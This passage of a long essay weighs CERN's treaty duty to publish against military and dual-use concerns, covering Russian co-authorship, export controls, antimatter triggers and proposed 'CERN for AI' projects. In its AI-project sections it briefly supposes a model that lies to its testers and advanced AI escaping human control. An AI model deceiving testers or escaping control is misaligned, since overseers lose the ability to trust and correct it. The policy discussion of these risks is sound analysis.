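Researchers estimated that the dispute had delayed dozens of ATLAS papers, Research Professional News reported in *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship*. *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023) says that the big experiments at CERN put all their publications on hold. That is probably a slight exaggeration, because ATLAS and CMS both published papers in Nature in July 2022, for the tenth anniversary of the Higgs discovery. The Japanese experiment, Belle II, had avoided the problem by leaving every author's institute off its papers.

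The four large LHC collaborations agreed on a more selective policy in February 2023. Their boards had voted on three options, and the most support went to "option C", which Mnich presented to the smaller experiments in slides from CERN (2023). Authors at Russian and Belarusian institutes, or at JINR, sign with their names and an ORCID number, which identifies a researcher regardless of employer. The phrase "affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN" replaces the institute's name in the paper. The journal also receives a complete list that includes all the institutes.

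Publication then resumed. PNPI, a nuclear physics institute near St Petersburg, lists among its publications a CMS paper in the June 2023 volume of the Journal of High Energy Physics whose authors include a dozen of its physicists. The compromise could not last indefinitely, because from December 2024 no agreement covered the Russian institutes. CERN keeps their former members on its papers for a year, as it does with anyone who leaves a collaboration.

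The collaborations seem to have kept posting preprints while journal publication was on hold. If so, the dispute mainly delayed refereeing and formal credit, and other physicists could still read the work. It did not breach Article II.1, since the article sets no deadline and does not require publication in a journal. Still, a war had interrupted journal publication at a laboratory that had promised openness by treaty. The pressure came at least partly from the scientists' own concerns about whom they were seen with.

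### Lasers, crates and export licences

Governments can stop equipment at a border more easily than they can stop ideas. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep a common list of goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, or would sell only with permission. One aim was to keep Soviet engineers from taking Western machines apart to learn how they worked.

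CERN ran into these controls when it agreed in 1967 to equip the new accelerator at Serpukhov, then the most powerful in the world. CERN was to supply a beam extraction system and a device that sorts the beam's particles with radio-frequency fields. The equipment included 22 commercial components from six countries. Hof and colleagues found that the European governments gave permission, but the United States blocked a laser and some similar items, so the Serpukhov staff had to find replacements.

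Swiss officials were helpful throughout. CERN obtained a licence for a shipment to Dubna by showing that its own assembly and development work made up most of the shipment's value, and the restricted foreign parts only a small share. It could also declare the contents of the crates itself. Judging the shipment by value suited CERN but did not address CoCom's concern, because a cheap component can contain the most sensitive technology in a machine.

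The arrangement further weakened the controls by bringing Soviet specialists to CERN to learn how the apparatus worked and having mixed teams build and test it. The embargo was meant to stop engineers from reconstructing the apparatus, but it was of limited use when the designers were teaching them to run it. CERN's restrictions since 2022 are stricter, because they cover materials, money and staff exchanges in both directions.

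A 2021 EU regulation controls exports of dual-use goods and technology. Agustín Sabio Vera explains in his section of Altmann and colleagues that it covers emails, files on shared servers and international publications as well as physical shipments. In principle, a physicist in an EU member state could therefore need a licence to send a design to a colleague abroad or to publish it.

The regulation exempts basic research and information already in the public domain. It defines basic research roughly as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. CERN's physics fits that definition almost perfectly. Like the military exclusion, the exemption depends on the purpose of the research, not on how the findings might be used. A magnet design or a fast electronic circuit is a harder case, because it has a practical aim even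 if the machine it belongs to has none. Sabio Vera complains that the definitions are vague and leave universities unsure of the law. A cautious institute might therefore hold back some technical work without anyone outside noticing.

### The argument over dual-use research

CERN has found it relatively easy to exclude military research because many of its partner laboratories also did civilian work, but that is changing. In January 2024 the European Commission called for more research with both civilian and military aims, and in March the German research ministry proposed funding incentives for civilian and military institutions to work together. A German expert commission recommended ending the separation between civilian and military research where appropriate. That same year, Bavaria passed a law that pushes its universities to co-operate with the army and forbids them to adopt civil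 clauses, which are commitments to do only peaceful research.

Altmann and colleagues describe these proposals as opponents, but the case for them is not hard to reconstruct. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made European governments want better weapons soon, and many of the relevant technologies, such as drones, sensors and AI, come from civilian research. If civilian and military research stay separate, the state may pay twice for the same knowledge. The German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, add that academic research shares responsibility for protecting the democratic order. Their joint committee on security-relevant research also doubts that civil clauses are always lawful, since the German constitution guarantees freedom of research and a scientist might choose to work on defence.

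Opponents of dropping DESY's restriction to peaceful research give practical as well as moral reasons. Glazov points out that military projects would require the laboratory to limit access to its buildings and data. They would also make the laboratory, which is in the middle of Hamburg, a more attractive target for hackers and, in a war, perhaps for missiles. Glazov also doubts that other countries would invest in a laboratory that did military work as Russia invested in the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates. Russia paid about 27 per cent of its construction costs, though Russia's case suggests that war can damage such a partnership even when the laboratory is civilian. Ellis adds that DESY could perhaps remain CERN's partner only if a fence divided its campus.

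Glazov wants military research done in dedicated facilities away from cities, so the two sides disagree mainly about where the work should happen. The opponents argue persuasively that mixing it into an open laboratory would make the laboratory less open. Their claim that separate facilities would give governments the same results at the same price is less convincing. One of them, the physicist Jürgen Scheffran, also acknowledges that a civil clause cannot prevent civilian research from turning out to be useful to an army.

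If more universities and national laboratories take on military projects, CERN will have to require more separation between that work and its own, accept fewer partners, or become less strict about whom it works with. Only the last would directly weaken the Convention's exclusion of military work, and the Council could let that happen without amending the Convention.

### Has CERN ever withheld a result for security?

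There is no known case of CERN keeping a physics result secret because a government thought it dangerous. This is limited evidence that none exists, since a well-kept secret would remain unknown. The evidence is stronger for the large LHC experiments, where thousands of people see the results before publication. Hundreds of physicists lost their place at CERN in 2024, many unwillingly and after years on the experiments. Those who spoke to T-invariant complained about lost access and the prospects of young researchers, not about suppressed findings, although they had a strong motive to mention any they knew of.

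The evidence is weaker for technology, because CERN keeps some drawings and know-how confidential for commercial reasons, and an outsider could not easily tell if the real reason were security. CERN's rules also allow staff to withhold software over a specific security concern. Information that a member state withholds under the security reservation never becomes a CERN result, so its absence from CERN's publications doesn't show whether CERN itself withholds results for security reasons.

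The simplest explanation for the lack of suppressed results may be that no government ever asked CERN to suppress one. The Council's treatment of Russia shows that governments will use CERN to put pressure on a rival, even when this does some harm to the science, but they did it by excluding people. They would have had a reason to stop a paper only if it contained something an army wanted and could not get elsewhere.

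## Whether CERN's physics was ever of military use

According to the precondition, governments never tried to stop a CERN paper because none was worth stopping. Whether that is true depends partly on the date, because the physics could later have proved more useful than governments expected in 1953, and they could then have come to regret the publication duty.

The answer also depends on what an army would want from a particle physics laboratory. Hof and colleagues report that in November 1955 Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the ministry responsible for Soviet nuclear weapons, wrote to warn the Communist Party's Central Committee about CERN. He said the United States would make extensive use of its results and of "the European scientists working in it". An army might also want the designs of CERN's machines. CERN's treaty duty to publish certainly covers the results, but it may not cover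 the designs, and it doesn't apply to what physicists do after they leave.

### What governments could know in 1953

Accelerator technology had already helped to make an atomic bomb. During the war Ernest Lawrence's laboratory adapted the cyclotron into the calutron, which uses a large magnet to separate uranium isotopes, and calutrons enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. In 1950 Lawrence began the Materials Testing Accelerator at Livermore, California. Its beam of deuterons (nuclei of heavy hydrogen) was to knock neutrons out of a target. Uranium around the target would absorb the neutrons and turn into plutonium.

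The United States wanted an accelerator that could make bomb material because it depended on imported uranium ore and feared running short. Then prospectors found large deposits at home, and in 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission gave up its plans for a full-size plant. When European governments signed the CERN Convention a year later, the United States had recently chosen reactors over accelerators for making bomb material.

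Reactors had already proved better than accelerators for making research isotopes. According to Krige, the Commission estimated that its reactors at Oak Ridge could make 200 millicuries of carbon-14 in a few weeks for about $10,000. Matching that output would have taken a thousand cyclotrons and well over $1 million. Once CERN's founders had left out the reactor, a government that wanted plutonium therefore had little reason to want CERN's equipment. The planned synchrotron was also unsuitable because it would give very high energy to rather few protons, whereas making plutonium in quantity takes an enormous number of particles.

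*Antimatter weapons (1946-1986)*, by Andre Gsponer and Jean-Pierre Hurni, traces the idea of an antimatter weapon to February 1946, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Soviet newspapers had hailed a supposed discovery of the negative proton, or antiproton, as a new way to make atomic bombs. Gsponer had worked at CERN from 1971, and he and Hurni wrote from a small independent institute in Geneva. They also say that by 1950 physicists were studying whether antimatter could ignite deuterium and tritium, the fuel of a hydrogen bomb. Judging by their titles, the two papers they cite had a narrower subject, how negative particles slow down in hydrogen and how antiprotons might annihilate, so the military purpose looks like an inference. Nobody had made an antiproton yet, and theorists could not say exactly what one would do when it met a nucleus.

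Gsponer and Hurni have better evidence of military interest for 1956, the year after physicists in Berkeley made the first antiprotons. Edward Teller and his student Hans-Peter Duerr suggested that an antiproton annihilating inside a heavy nucleus would blow the nucleus apart and deposit a lot of energy nearby. Experimenters could not easily test this, so they turned to kaons, short-lived particles that open laboratories were studying for their own sake. Gsponer and Hurni cite a secret Livermore report on weapons development from July 1956 as evidence that kaons interested weapons designers too.

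A well-informed government in 1953 could therefore reasonably expect CERN's findings to help little with weapons for a long time, though it could not be certain. Within three years, some bomb designers were following particle physics closely.

### A microgram of antimatter

In the 1980s CERN was the only place that could both collect antiprotons and slow them down. On the night of 17 July 1986 an American-led team there held some in an electromagnetic trap for about ten minutes.

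An antiproton has the same mass as a proton and the opposite charge. When the two meet, they annihilate and all their mass becomes energy. Using CERN's measurements of what antiprotons do inside nuclei, Gsponer and Hurni calculated in 1985 that one microgram of antihydrogen could replace the several kilograms of plutonium that set off a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb would produce little radioactive fallout. Arms-control treaties dealt only with fissile materials, so any country with the ability could build one freely. In *Antimatter underestimated*, a 1987 letter to Nature, they called for an immediate ban on all research related to antimatter.

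The American military was interested as well. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had been studying antimatter for the US Air Force since 1983. The possible uses it listed were fuel for anti-missile rockets, power supplies for military platforms in orbit, beam weapons and some classified "special weapons roles". According to Gsponer and Hurni's summary of its report, the United States did not need its own antiproton factory in the near future, as long as researchers could bottle CERN's antiprotons and take them home. They add that Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had scientists at CERN, and that the Air Force sponsored the leader of the team that trapped the first antiprotons.

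If the Air Force paid for an experiment at CERN because it wanted a weapon, the payment is hard to reconcile with the military exclusion. But the visitors described their work as fundamental research, and comparing the masses of the proton and the antiproton is fundamental research whoever pays for it. Gsponer and Hurni also note that Los Alamos scientists withdrew four papers from a 1986 conference in Madrid ten days before it opened. They think the American authorities intervened. That may have happened, although RAND had published a version of its own study a year earlier. Either way, the Americans would have been withholding their own ideas about applications, while CERN went on publishing the physics.

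How seriously to take the threat depends on the quantities. A microgram of antimatter annihilates with a microgram of ordinary matter, so two micrograms of mass become energy:

E = mc² = (2 × 10⁻⁹ kg) × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² = 1.8 × 10⁸ joules

Annihilating a microgram of antimatter releases 50 kilowatt-hours, about the energy in 43 kilograms of TNT. That would make a weak bomb by itself, so the proposal was to use the antimatter as a trigger.

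One antiproton weighs 1.67 × 10⁻²⁴ grams, so a microgram contains about 6 × 10¹⁷ of them. CERN's Antiproton Decelerator delivers about 3 × 10⁷ every two minutes, according to the *Summary Report of the Physics Beyond Colliders Study at CERN* (2025). That is 250,000 a second, and at that rate a microgram would take

(6 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (2.5 × 10⁵ per second) = 2.4 × 10¹² seconds, or about 76,000 years.

*Production and study of antideuterium with the GBAR beamline* (2024) gives a somewhat higher figure, about 5 × 10⁷ antiprotons entering the decelerator per shot, with a shot every 110 seconds. The table compares these rates with the two in Gsponer and Hurni's paper.

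| Rate | Antiprotons per second | Time to make a microgram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the Antiproton Decelerator | 250,000 | 76,000 years |
| Entering the Antiproton Decelerator | 450,000 | 42,000 years |
| CERN in 1986, according to Gsponer and Hurni | 10 million | 1,900 years |
| Needed for at least one trigger a day | 10 trillion | 17 hours |

CERN's output has apparently fallen since 1986. The present decelerator replaced a larger set of machines that also supplied a collider.

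CERN publicly responds to worries about antimatter bombs by saying that it makes far too little antimatter for one. It says that even if it used its accelerators for nothing else, it could produce no more than about a billionth of a gram a year, so a gram would take about a billion years. In a brochure, CERN (2009) puts the time at more than two billion years. CERN estimates on one page that all the antimatter it has ever made would light a 60-watt bulb for four hours, but on another page it gives a few minutes. CERN physicist Rolf Landua says in Live Science's *Will Antimatter Destroy the World?* that "we do not have to worry about military applications."

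CERN estimates that making a gram of antimatter at its maximum output would take a billion years. This is a good reply to Dan Brown's novel *Angels and Demons*, in which a secret society threatens the Vatican with a quarter of a gram of antimatter stolen from CERN. It is a weaker reply to somebody who needs only a millionth of a gram, which would take a thousand years at the same rate.

The energy required is a stronger argument against antimatter triggers. CERN estimates that making antimatter takes about a billion times the energy it contains. A microgram would therefore take 25 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly two fifths of the electricity Switzerland uses in a year, and plutonium already does the same job. That rules out such triggers in practice, though the laws of physics allow them. In October 1985 Carlo Rubbia, a future Director-General, told a colloquium in Paris that other techniques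 might collect antiprotons a thousand times more efficiently. If the energy required fell in proportion, one large power station could supply a trigger a day. But Rubbia was optimistic about these quantities. In the speech, which Gsponer and Hurni quote, he put CERN's output at a nanogram a day, about 700 times the amount implied by their own figure.

Storage has come further than production. At the same colloquium, Robert Klapisch, CERN's director of research, forecast that in three or four years CERN could put 100 million or a billion antiprotons on a truck. The BASE collaboration's *Antiproton storage and transport records achieved* (2026) reports that a truck carried 92 in March 2026. The trap lost none of them on the eight-kilometre trip around the site, and the physicists kept antiprotons in it for more than a month. The pressure in the trap was below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ millibars, close to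 what Gsponer and Hurni had thought storage for years would require. A microgram of antiprotons would contain about 6.5 × 10¹⁵ times as many as the truck carried.

Antimatter could in principle set off a weapon, and an air force did look into it, but the critics badly misjudged how close such a weapon was. In their Nature letter, Gsponer and Hurni put known technology only "a couple of orders of magnitudes" short of making micrograms a day. In their longer paper, they put CERN's output too low by a factor of a million.

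The episode is still a small problem for the precondition. CERN continued to publish its antimatter research after defence analysts had taken an interest in it, and no member state appears to have asked it to stop. The military wanted the antiprotons themselves at least as much as the papers. CERN could have refused to let anybody take antiprotons away and still have met its publication duty, because that duty covers results, not particles.

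### Beam weapons

Weapons researchers have had more use for machines like CERN's than for its discoveries. In the 1980s the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, paid for work on particle beams that could damage missiles in space or help distinguish warheads from decoys. The Earth's magnetic field bends a beam of charged particles, so the engineers accelerated hydrogen atoms carrying an extra electron, then stripped off that electron to produce a neutral beam. In July 1989 Los Alamos launched a small accelerator of this kind on a rocket and fired its beam above the atmosphere.

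The beam never became a weapon. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society found that designers would have to raise the accelerator's voltage about a hundredfold and also increase the share of time it runs. The programme faded after the Cold War.

The accelerator on the rocket was a radio-frequency quadrupole, the type that CERN later made smaller and licensed as the HF-RFQ. The Soviet physicists Ilya Kapchinsky and Vladimir Teplyakov invented it and published the idea in 1970. American weapons researchers therefore got the design for one of their main components from an openly published Soviet paper.

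That weakens the claim that accelerator physics is harmless to publish, but the paper did not come from CERN. CERN's best-known contribution to accelerator physics is stochastic cooling, which squeezes antiprotons into a dense beam. Colliders and antimatter experiments have used it, and there is no public evidence of its use in a weapon.

### From a finding to a weapon

No documented weapon depends on a discovery made at CERN. The W and Z bosons, which CERN discovered in 1983, and the Higgs boson all decay almost instantly, and making one takes vastly more energy than it gives back, so engineers can't build anything with them. Bomb designers need to know how nuclei behave at energies far below those of the LHC. Fission, by contrast, releases energy from a metal that can be mined, and every nucleus that splits frees neutrons that can split more. It went from a laboratory bench in Berlin to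 a test explosion in New Mexico in under seven years, so the slowness of basic research alone doesn't explain why CERN's discoveries have not led to weapons.

CERN does measure some of that behaviour. Since 2001, physicists at its neutron facility, n_TOF, have measured how readily various nuclei capture neutrons or split, including isotopes of uranium and plutonium. The measurements are meant for work on reactors, nuclear waste and astrophysics. But specialists combine such measurements in public data libraries, and American weapons laboratories help to compile one of these libraries and use it in simulations. A CERN measurement has quite possibly been used in a calculation about a warhead. If so, it gave hardly any military advantage, since every state can read the same library and the established nuclear powers have their own measurements.

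A clearer link between CERN and a weapons programme is Jafar Dhia Jafar, who worked at CERN in the 1970s and led Iraq's secret attempt to enrich uranium in the 1980s. UN inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991. Iraq had built calutrons, a technology that the United States had made public decades before. Experience with large magnets and particle beams presumably helped with this, but CERN's papers on particle collisions would not have.

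The premise that CERN's work has no military use therefore holds best for its findings, less well for its accelerator technology, and least well for the people it trains. A jointly controlled AI advisor could not rely on the same separation between findings and engineering, because an answer about how to build a weapon might already contain the engineering.

### Fusion, a field that CERN turned down

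In 1958 CERN had a chance to enter fusion research, which was just coming out of secrecy. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. Hydrogen bombs use it, and physicists hoped to control it to generate electricity. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had worked on it in secret since the early 1950s. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) recounts that they released their research on magnetic confinement, which uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas in place, for a United Nations conference in Geneva that September. The other main approach, inertial confinement, uses laser pulses or particle beams. Governments kept it classified because its physics is close to that of thermonuclear weapons.

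CERN was interested in fusion mostly for internal reasons. Its proton synchrotron was nearly finished, and both the Director-General, Cornelis Bakker, and John Adams, who was building the machine, feared losing their engineers. They proposed a joint study with Euratom, the new civil nuclear body. Britain's Patrick Blackett objected that fusion went beyond basic research and might lead to patent problems. Bakker replied that co-operation should not change CERN's policy of being "a completely open institute".

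On 20 June 1958 the Council members outside Euratom blocked the plan. A week later the Council adopted a weaker version shaped by the British delegation. A study group would review the state of the field and make recommendations but do no research, and Euratom could only send observers. H.L. Verry, who advised the delegation, admitted in a confidential note that people could see this as "sabotage" of what the French and Italians wanted. On 3 July Britain and the United States signed a defence agreement that restored their nuclear collaboration.

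The group met three times by March 1959. Its members compared surveys of each other's work and recommended against a joint laboratory. CERN's leadership, by then including Bakker, suggested that CERN should stay out of a field of commercial and strategic significance. Adams continued the meetings informally until 1964 and meanwhile became the first director of Culham, Britain's new fusion laboratory.

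Hof mainly blames British opposition for ending the exchange. Britain wanted to protect its position as America's nuclear partner, hoped for commercial gains from fusion power, and disliked Euratom. Secrecy was not the direct cause, since the group was discussing work that governments had already released. CERN had its own reasons to hold back, because fusion would have competed with accelerators for money and staff. On its own, the case is a poor test of military value, because Britain might well have obstructed a European competitor even if fusion had had no connection with bombs.

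CERN's physics remained harmless partly by choice. When CERN's managers recognised in 1959 that a neighbouring field was strategically important, they left it to others. A defender of the precondition can count this in its favour. But CERN gave up research opportunities to keep its results harmless, so their harmlessness was not simply a fact of nature that made openness easy.

In the 1970s, while Adams was a Director-General, some of CERN's staff studied using accelerator beams for inertial confinement fusion, which governments had still only partly declassified. Two of them, Kjell Johnsen and Cornelis Zilverschoon, took part in a Euratom study group on the subject that began in 1977. In 1984 Jacques Grinevald, Gsponer and two co-authors published *La Quadrature du CERN*, a book critical of the laboratory. According to Hof, they used the inertial confinement work, among other examples, to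 argue that the Convention was flexible enough to allow applied research. *Fourth Generation Nuclear Weapons* lists a magazine article by Gsponer and Grinevald whose French title means that NATO had trapped CERN's particle physics.

The fusion work supports the book's point about applied research. It supports the claim about NATO much more weakly, because the beams might equally have driven a power station, and Hof mentions no CERN result that stayed secret.

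### Euratom's security grades

Euratom is a better test because five of its six founders (Belgium, France, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany) had also founded CERN. They signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957, less than four years after the CERN Convention. Like the Convention, the treaty set up joint research and provided for members to share the knowledge it produced. But Article 24 applies a security system to information from the research programme if disclosing it could harm the defence interests of any member state.

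Euratom's classification procedure favours secrecy. A 1958 regulation created four security grades, from Restricted to Top Secret. When the Commission, which runs Euratom, thinks that information is sensitive, it assigns a provisional grade and tells the member states, which have three months to ask for that grade to be kept, changed or removed. The highest grade that any of them requests then applies, and the Council can lower it only unanimously. One government can therefore keep a Euratom finding secret against the wishes of all the others, but no government has such a veto at CERN.

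The obvious explanation for the difference between the two treaties is their subject, since Euratom's included reactors and the materials for bombs. A change of principle is harder to argue, because the governments had presumably not stopped believing in open science within four years. American policy doesn't explain the difference well either, because the United States backed both organisations. Article 24 of the Euratom treaty covers only defence interests, and separate rules cover patents and licences, so military value is easier to separate from commercial secrecy here than in the fusion dispute.

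The comparison is limited because the treaty shows which powers governments wanted, not how often they used them. Euratom also worked more closely with national nuclear programmes, including that of France, which tested its first bomb in 1960. A government might have wanted security grades partly because outsiders could work out its own secrets from joint findings, even if those findings had little military value on their own. Still, nearly the same states promised to publish everything in one nuclear field and reserved the right to classify in another, and military value is the most natural explanation for the difference.

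### A peaceful space agency takes on defence work

The European Space Agency (ESA) shows what can happen when the members of an open scientific organisation change their minds about what they need from it. Its 1975 convention commits it to co-operation in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes". ESA also has a duty, much like CERN's, to publish scientific results or make them widely available after the scientists responsible for the experiment have had first use of them.

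In November 2025 ministers from ESA's member states met in Bremen and agreed on a record budget of about €22 billion. It included over a billion euros for European Resilience from Space, a programme to give governments secure communications, navigation and frequent images of the Earth for both civil emergencies and defence. ESA had already helped to develop dual-use systems such as Galileo, the European Union's navigation satellites, which have an encrypted service for governments. But its members had never given it a defence task so openly.

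They did this without amending the convention. Governments commonly read "peaceful" in space law as "non-aggressive", so a satellite can watch an army's movements and still count as peaceful. CERN's Council would find such a reading much harder to adopt, because the CERN Convention rules out any concern with military requirements. Watching an army for a defence ministry is plainly a military requirement, even though it may not be aggressive.

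ESA continues to publish what its space telescopes observe, while the governments that use the new system will presumably keep its most sensitive images to themselves. If so, the same states will have accepted openness for astronomy and secrecy for surveillance, as one would expect if the military value of the information mattered most. Military value does not explain the timing, however, because satellites could photograph armies decades before 2025. European governments changed their policy after Russia invaded Ukraine and they began to doubt how far they could rely on American satellites. Their interests determined when ESA took on defence work, while the military value of its different products probably determines which stay secret.

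## What planners of joint AI projects would publish

The European Space Agency can keep its astronomy open and its surveillance secret because they come from different programmes. A joint AI project would also have several products, and its planners must choose which to publish. Many of them call their project a "CERN for AI", by which they usually mean that states would pool money, computers and researchers, but they disagree widely about what it should publish.

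A project could publish research papers on how its staff built and trained a system, and safety findings on how the system can fail, how people could misuse it and what helps prevent either. It could release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the system or retrain it for another purpose, and the project could never take them back. The project could also publish the system's answers.

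For an AI system that advises governments, the answers are the closest equivalent of CERN's results, and the weights are more like the collider. CERN never had to decide whether to give its collider away, because a collider, unlike weights, can't be copied as a file. Planners of joint AI projects have written a good deal about who would get the weights and much less about who would get the answers.

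### Giving the model away

LAION, a German non-profit organisation that builds open datasets for AI research, would release nearly everything. In its *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), it asks governments for a public supercomputer with at least 100,000 specialised chips. Researchers would use it to develop models comparable to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and release them as open source. They would also make the training data public, so that outsiders could study what a model had learned and which data it had learned from.

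The petition responded to calls to slow AI research. It argues that if governments did so, companies and states would continue in secret, while public researchers would lose the ability to check the safety of advanced systems. It also argues that open models would let universities, small firms and public bodies adapt them on their own computers and keep control of their data, making them less dependent on a few large companies.

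Even this plan would restrict access to high-risk work, which would take place in safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those of biological laboratories. The results would go to society at large, but the petition doesn't explain what would happen to a model that such a laboratory considered too dangerous to release.

The petition does not discuss weapons either. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, rejected the comparison a month later in an interview with the news site Sifted, *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’* (Smith, 2023). He said AI models are "absolutely not like weapons", because people design weapons to cause damage. He compared the models to a magic wand, which some people would misuse but most would use well. He added that computer viruses have not overwhelmed the internet because most users have an interest in keeping it safe.

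Schuhmann's argument is about purpose, like the military exclusion in Article II.1. A general-purpose model would pass that test, as CERN's physics does. But the precondition concerns what an army could do with the knowledge, whatever the researchers intended. The comparison with viruses also works badly for biological weapons, since a handful of users could do irreversible harm even if everyone else behaved well. Schuhmann was also speaking in 2023, when AI systems were much worse at hacking than they are now. He accepted that there was some risk of disaster, and said that a democratic process should weigh it against benefits such as a cure for cancer.

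The petition attracted 3,627 signatures, and the website that hosted it marked it as failed, according to openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023).

### Guarding the weights of an open project

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, would closely guard the most capable models and be open about most other things. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a civilian project that starts with a few companies and countries and gradually takes in more. The members would first build data centres that could plausibly withstand the best state hackers, because otherwise somebody would steal whatever they made. Next they would agree on how to keep advanced systems safe. They would wait until both steps were done before combining their computers and methods to build an AI system well beyond human ability.

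Brundage would keep the model weights secret to prevent theft, but he opposes running the whole project in secret. A secretive project would miss outside criticism of its designs, and other countries might conclude that it was racing ahead of them and speed up. He therefore wants outside scientists to examine the models on site or through special interfaces. He also wants staff to be free to contradict any false claim by their leaders about who has access to what, and the public to have a say in how much risk the project takes.

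Brundage makes one large exception, for training methods. If everyone in the project knew all of them, a single defector could take them to a rival. He would therefore try dividing this knowledge between teams, so that the project took in ideas from around the world but released only some of them. A duty like CERN's would cover a paper on a better way to train a model, but under this plan the paper might never appear. He admits that such divisions could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. If so, it would have to rely on having more computing power than anyone else.

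Once the system was safe, people everywhere could query it remotely, perhaps up to a limit. They would have freer access to weaker versions, and the project might release the weights of some of those. Of the plans, this is probably the closest to CERN's arrangement, in which the machine stays on site and the world shares in the science. But Brundage says that today's large AI data centres are insecure and that the secure ones are small, so the plan depends on a data centre that is both large and secure, which did not exist when he wrote.

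### Deciding model by model

CFG, a think tank that wants Europe to build its own advanced AI, would decide how open each model is by how dangerous it is. In 2024 CFG proposed a project costing €30 to 35 billion over three years, mostly for data centres. Most of the research would be in a lower-security tier open to outside partners. A higher-security tier would hold models whose abilities passed risk thresholds, along with assessments of outside threats and some defensive technology.

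Its follow-up, *Building CERN for AI*, adds three stages of release. At first the project would open-source its models so start-ups and universities could build on them. When a model became too dangerous to open-source, qualified firms could license the weights in return for funding the research. For the most dangerous models, the project would keep the weights and itself run the system for customers.

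This approach is attractive because nobody has to guess how dangerous future models will be. A permanent duty to release the weights could one day help someone make a biological weapon, and permanent secrecy would keep Europe from using many harmless models. CFG also treats secrecy as the exception. Researchers who hid information without a clear security reason could lose their programme.

The stages become less open as models improve, so the more successful the project was, the less of its best work it would release. It would also start earning licence fees when it stopped giving the weights away, so an outsider could not easily tell whether a model had stayed closed because it was dangerous or because it was profitable. Outsiders have the same difficulty with CERN's confidential drawings.

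### When safety research is itself dangerous

Safety findings look like the easiest of the four products to share, since a method that prevents accidents protects everyone, including rivals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety research project modelled on CERN. It would give leading researchers computers and access to advanced models to look for technical ways to reduce the risks. However, the researchers might struggle to get that access, and the project might draw scarce safety researchers away from the companies that build the models.

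Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, sees a similar role for such a body, which could produce reliability tests, auditing tools and datasets for detecting bias that private companies have too little reason to supply. But the body probably wouldn't own the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies for information they would rather keep private. Some tests might require a copy of the model, which could leak. The researchers would presumably have to negotiate with the companies over what they could publish, a problem CERN avoids by owning its accelerators.

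In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) raise a more basic objection to publishing safety research. Today's models are hard to understand, so one way to make AI safer is to get the same abilities out of a much smaller model. If the consortium published such a method, somebody else could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful. The paper therefore proposes vetting research before sharing it, even with researchers from the consortium's own member states.

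MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation, initially 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its staff would work in separate compartments on machines cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

The case for such a severe approach is stronger than it may seem. A model can acquire dangerous abilities during training, so testing the finished product may come too late. Competing laboratories also have a reason to neglect safety, whereas a monopoly could stop work until it had proved its next step safe. If advanced AI might escape human control, publishing anything that helps others build it could undo these precautions.

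Hausenloy and colleagues admit that suppressing safety research might slow it down, because many independent groups would probably make faster progress. The Manhattan Project, their model for secrecy, is also a poor example, because spies inside it gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. They write in a footnote, without citing a source, that CERN scientists who work with classified information need SECRET-level clearance. This is hard to reconcile with CERN's record of openness. They mainly borrow from CERN the idea of concentrating unique equipment in one place. A later version of the plan, *Taking control* (2023), promises democratic oversight of the consortium, but voters would find it hard to oversee a closed facility whose research they could not read.

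In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered openness about safety methods and a project's goals likely to be good. But he thought openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer as developers approached very advanced AI. A developer far ahead of its rivals could spend six months on a safety measure and still win the race, but it would lose if publication had shrunk its lead to six weeks.

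Bostrom's view and MAGIC's are compatible if some safety findings help rivals much more than others. A report that a model lies to its testers would do little to help a rival build a better one, but a more efficient design would help a great deal. A joint project could probably publish findings of the first kind promptly. For the second kind, it would need reviewers who could stop a paper because of what readers might do with it. CERN's reviewers have never had that power.

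### Soldiers, customers and outsiders

The table lists other differences between the plans and CERN. Its entries for Ho and colleagues describe another body they proposed, a Frontier AI Collaborative that would obtain advanced systems and spread access to them.

| Plan | Military work | Commercial use | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuhmann and colleagues | No rule | Firms may adapt the open models | Anyone may use the models |
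| Brundage | Civilian, but perhaps with defensive work | Undecided | All may eventually join, including China |
| CFG | No exclusion; some defensive programmes | Licences and paid access | Trusted states may join; others have limited access |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | No rule | Members share the profits | All may join; those that don't face chip export controls |
| Ho and colleagues | Members might have to restrict military AI | Contracts with AI companies | Access is an incentive to join |

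None of the plans adopts CERN's military exclusion in full. Brundage comes closest, but military use is one of the things he is least sure about. He suggests the project might develop defensive technology and spread it around the world, so that no region could easily attack another. Publication would then be a form of arms control. CFG's defensive programmes could include intelligence gathering, which CERN's exclusion would probably rule out. CFG also acknowledges that research on AI for cybersecurity could be used for attacks.

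CFG goes much further than CERN on licences. Companies that paid for a programme could get part of the rights to its results, and members would divide revenue through a shareholder system designed to benefit smaller countries. CERN's transfer policy ranks dissemination above revenue. CFG has to give revenue more weight because its project would cost far more and is meant to pay for itself. Brundage left the question of licences to his readers.

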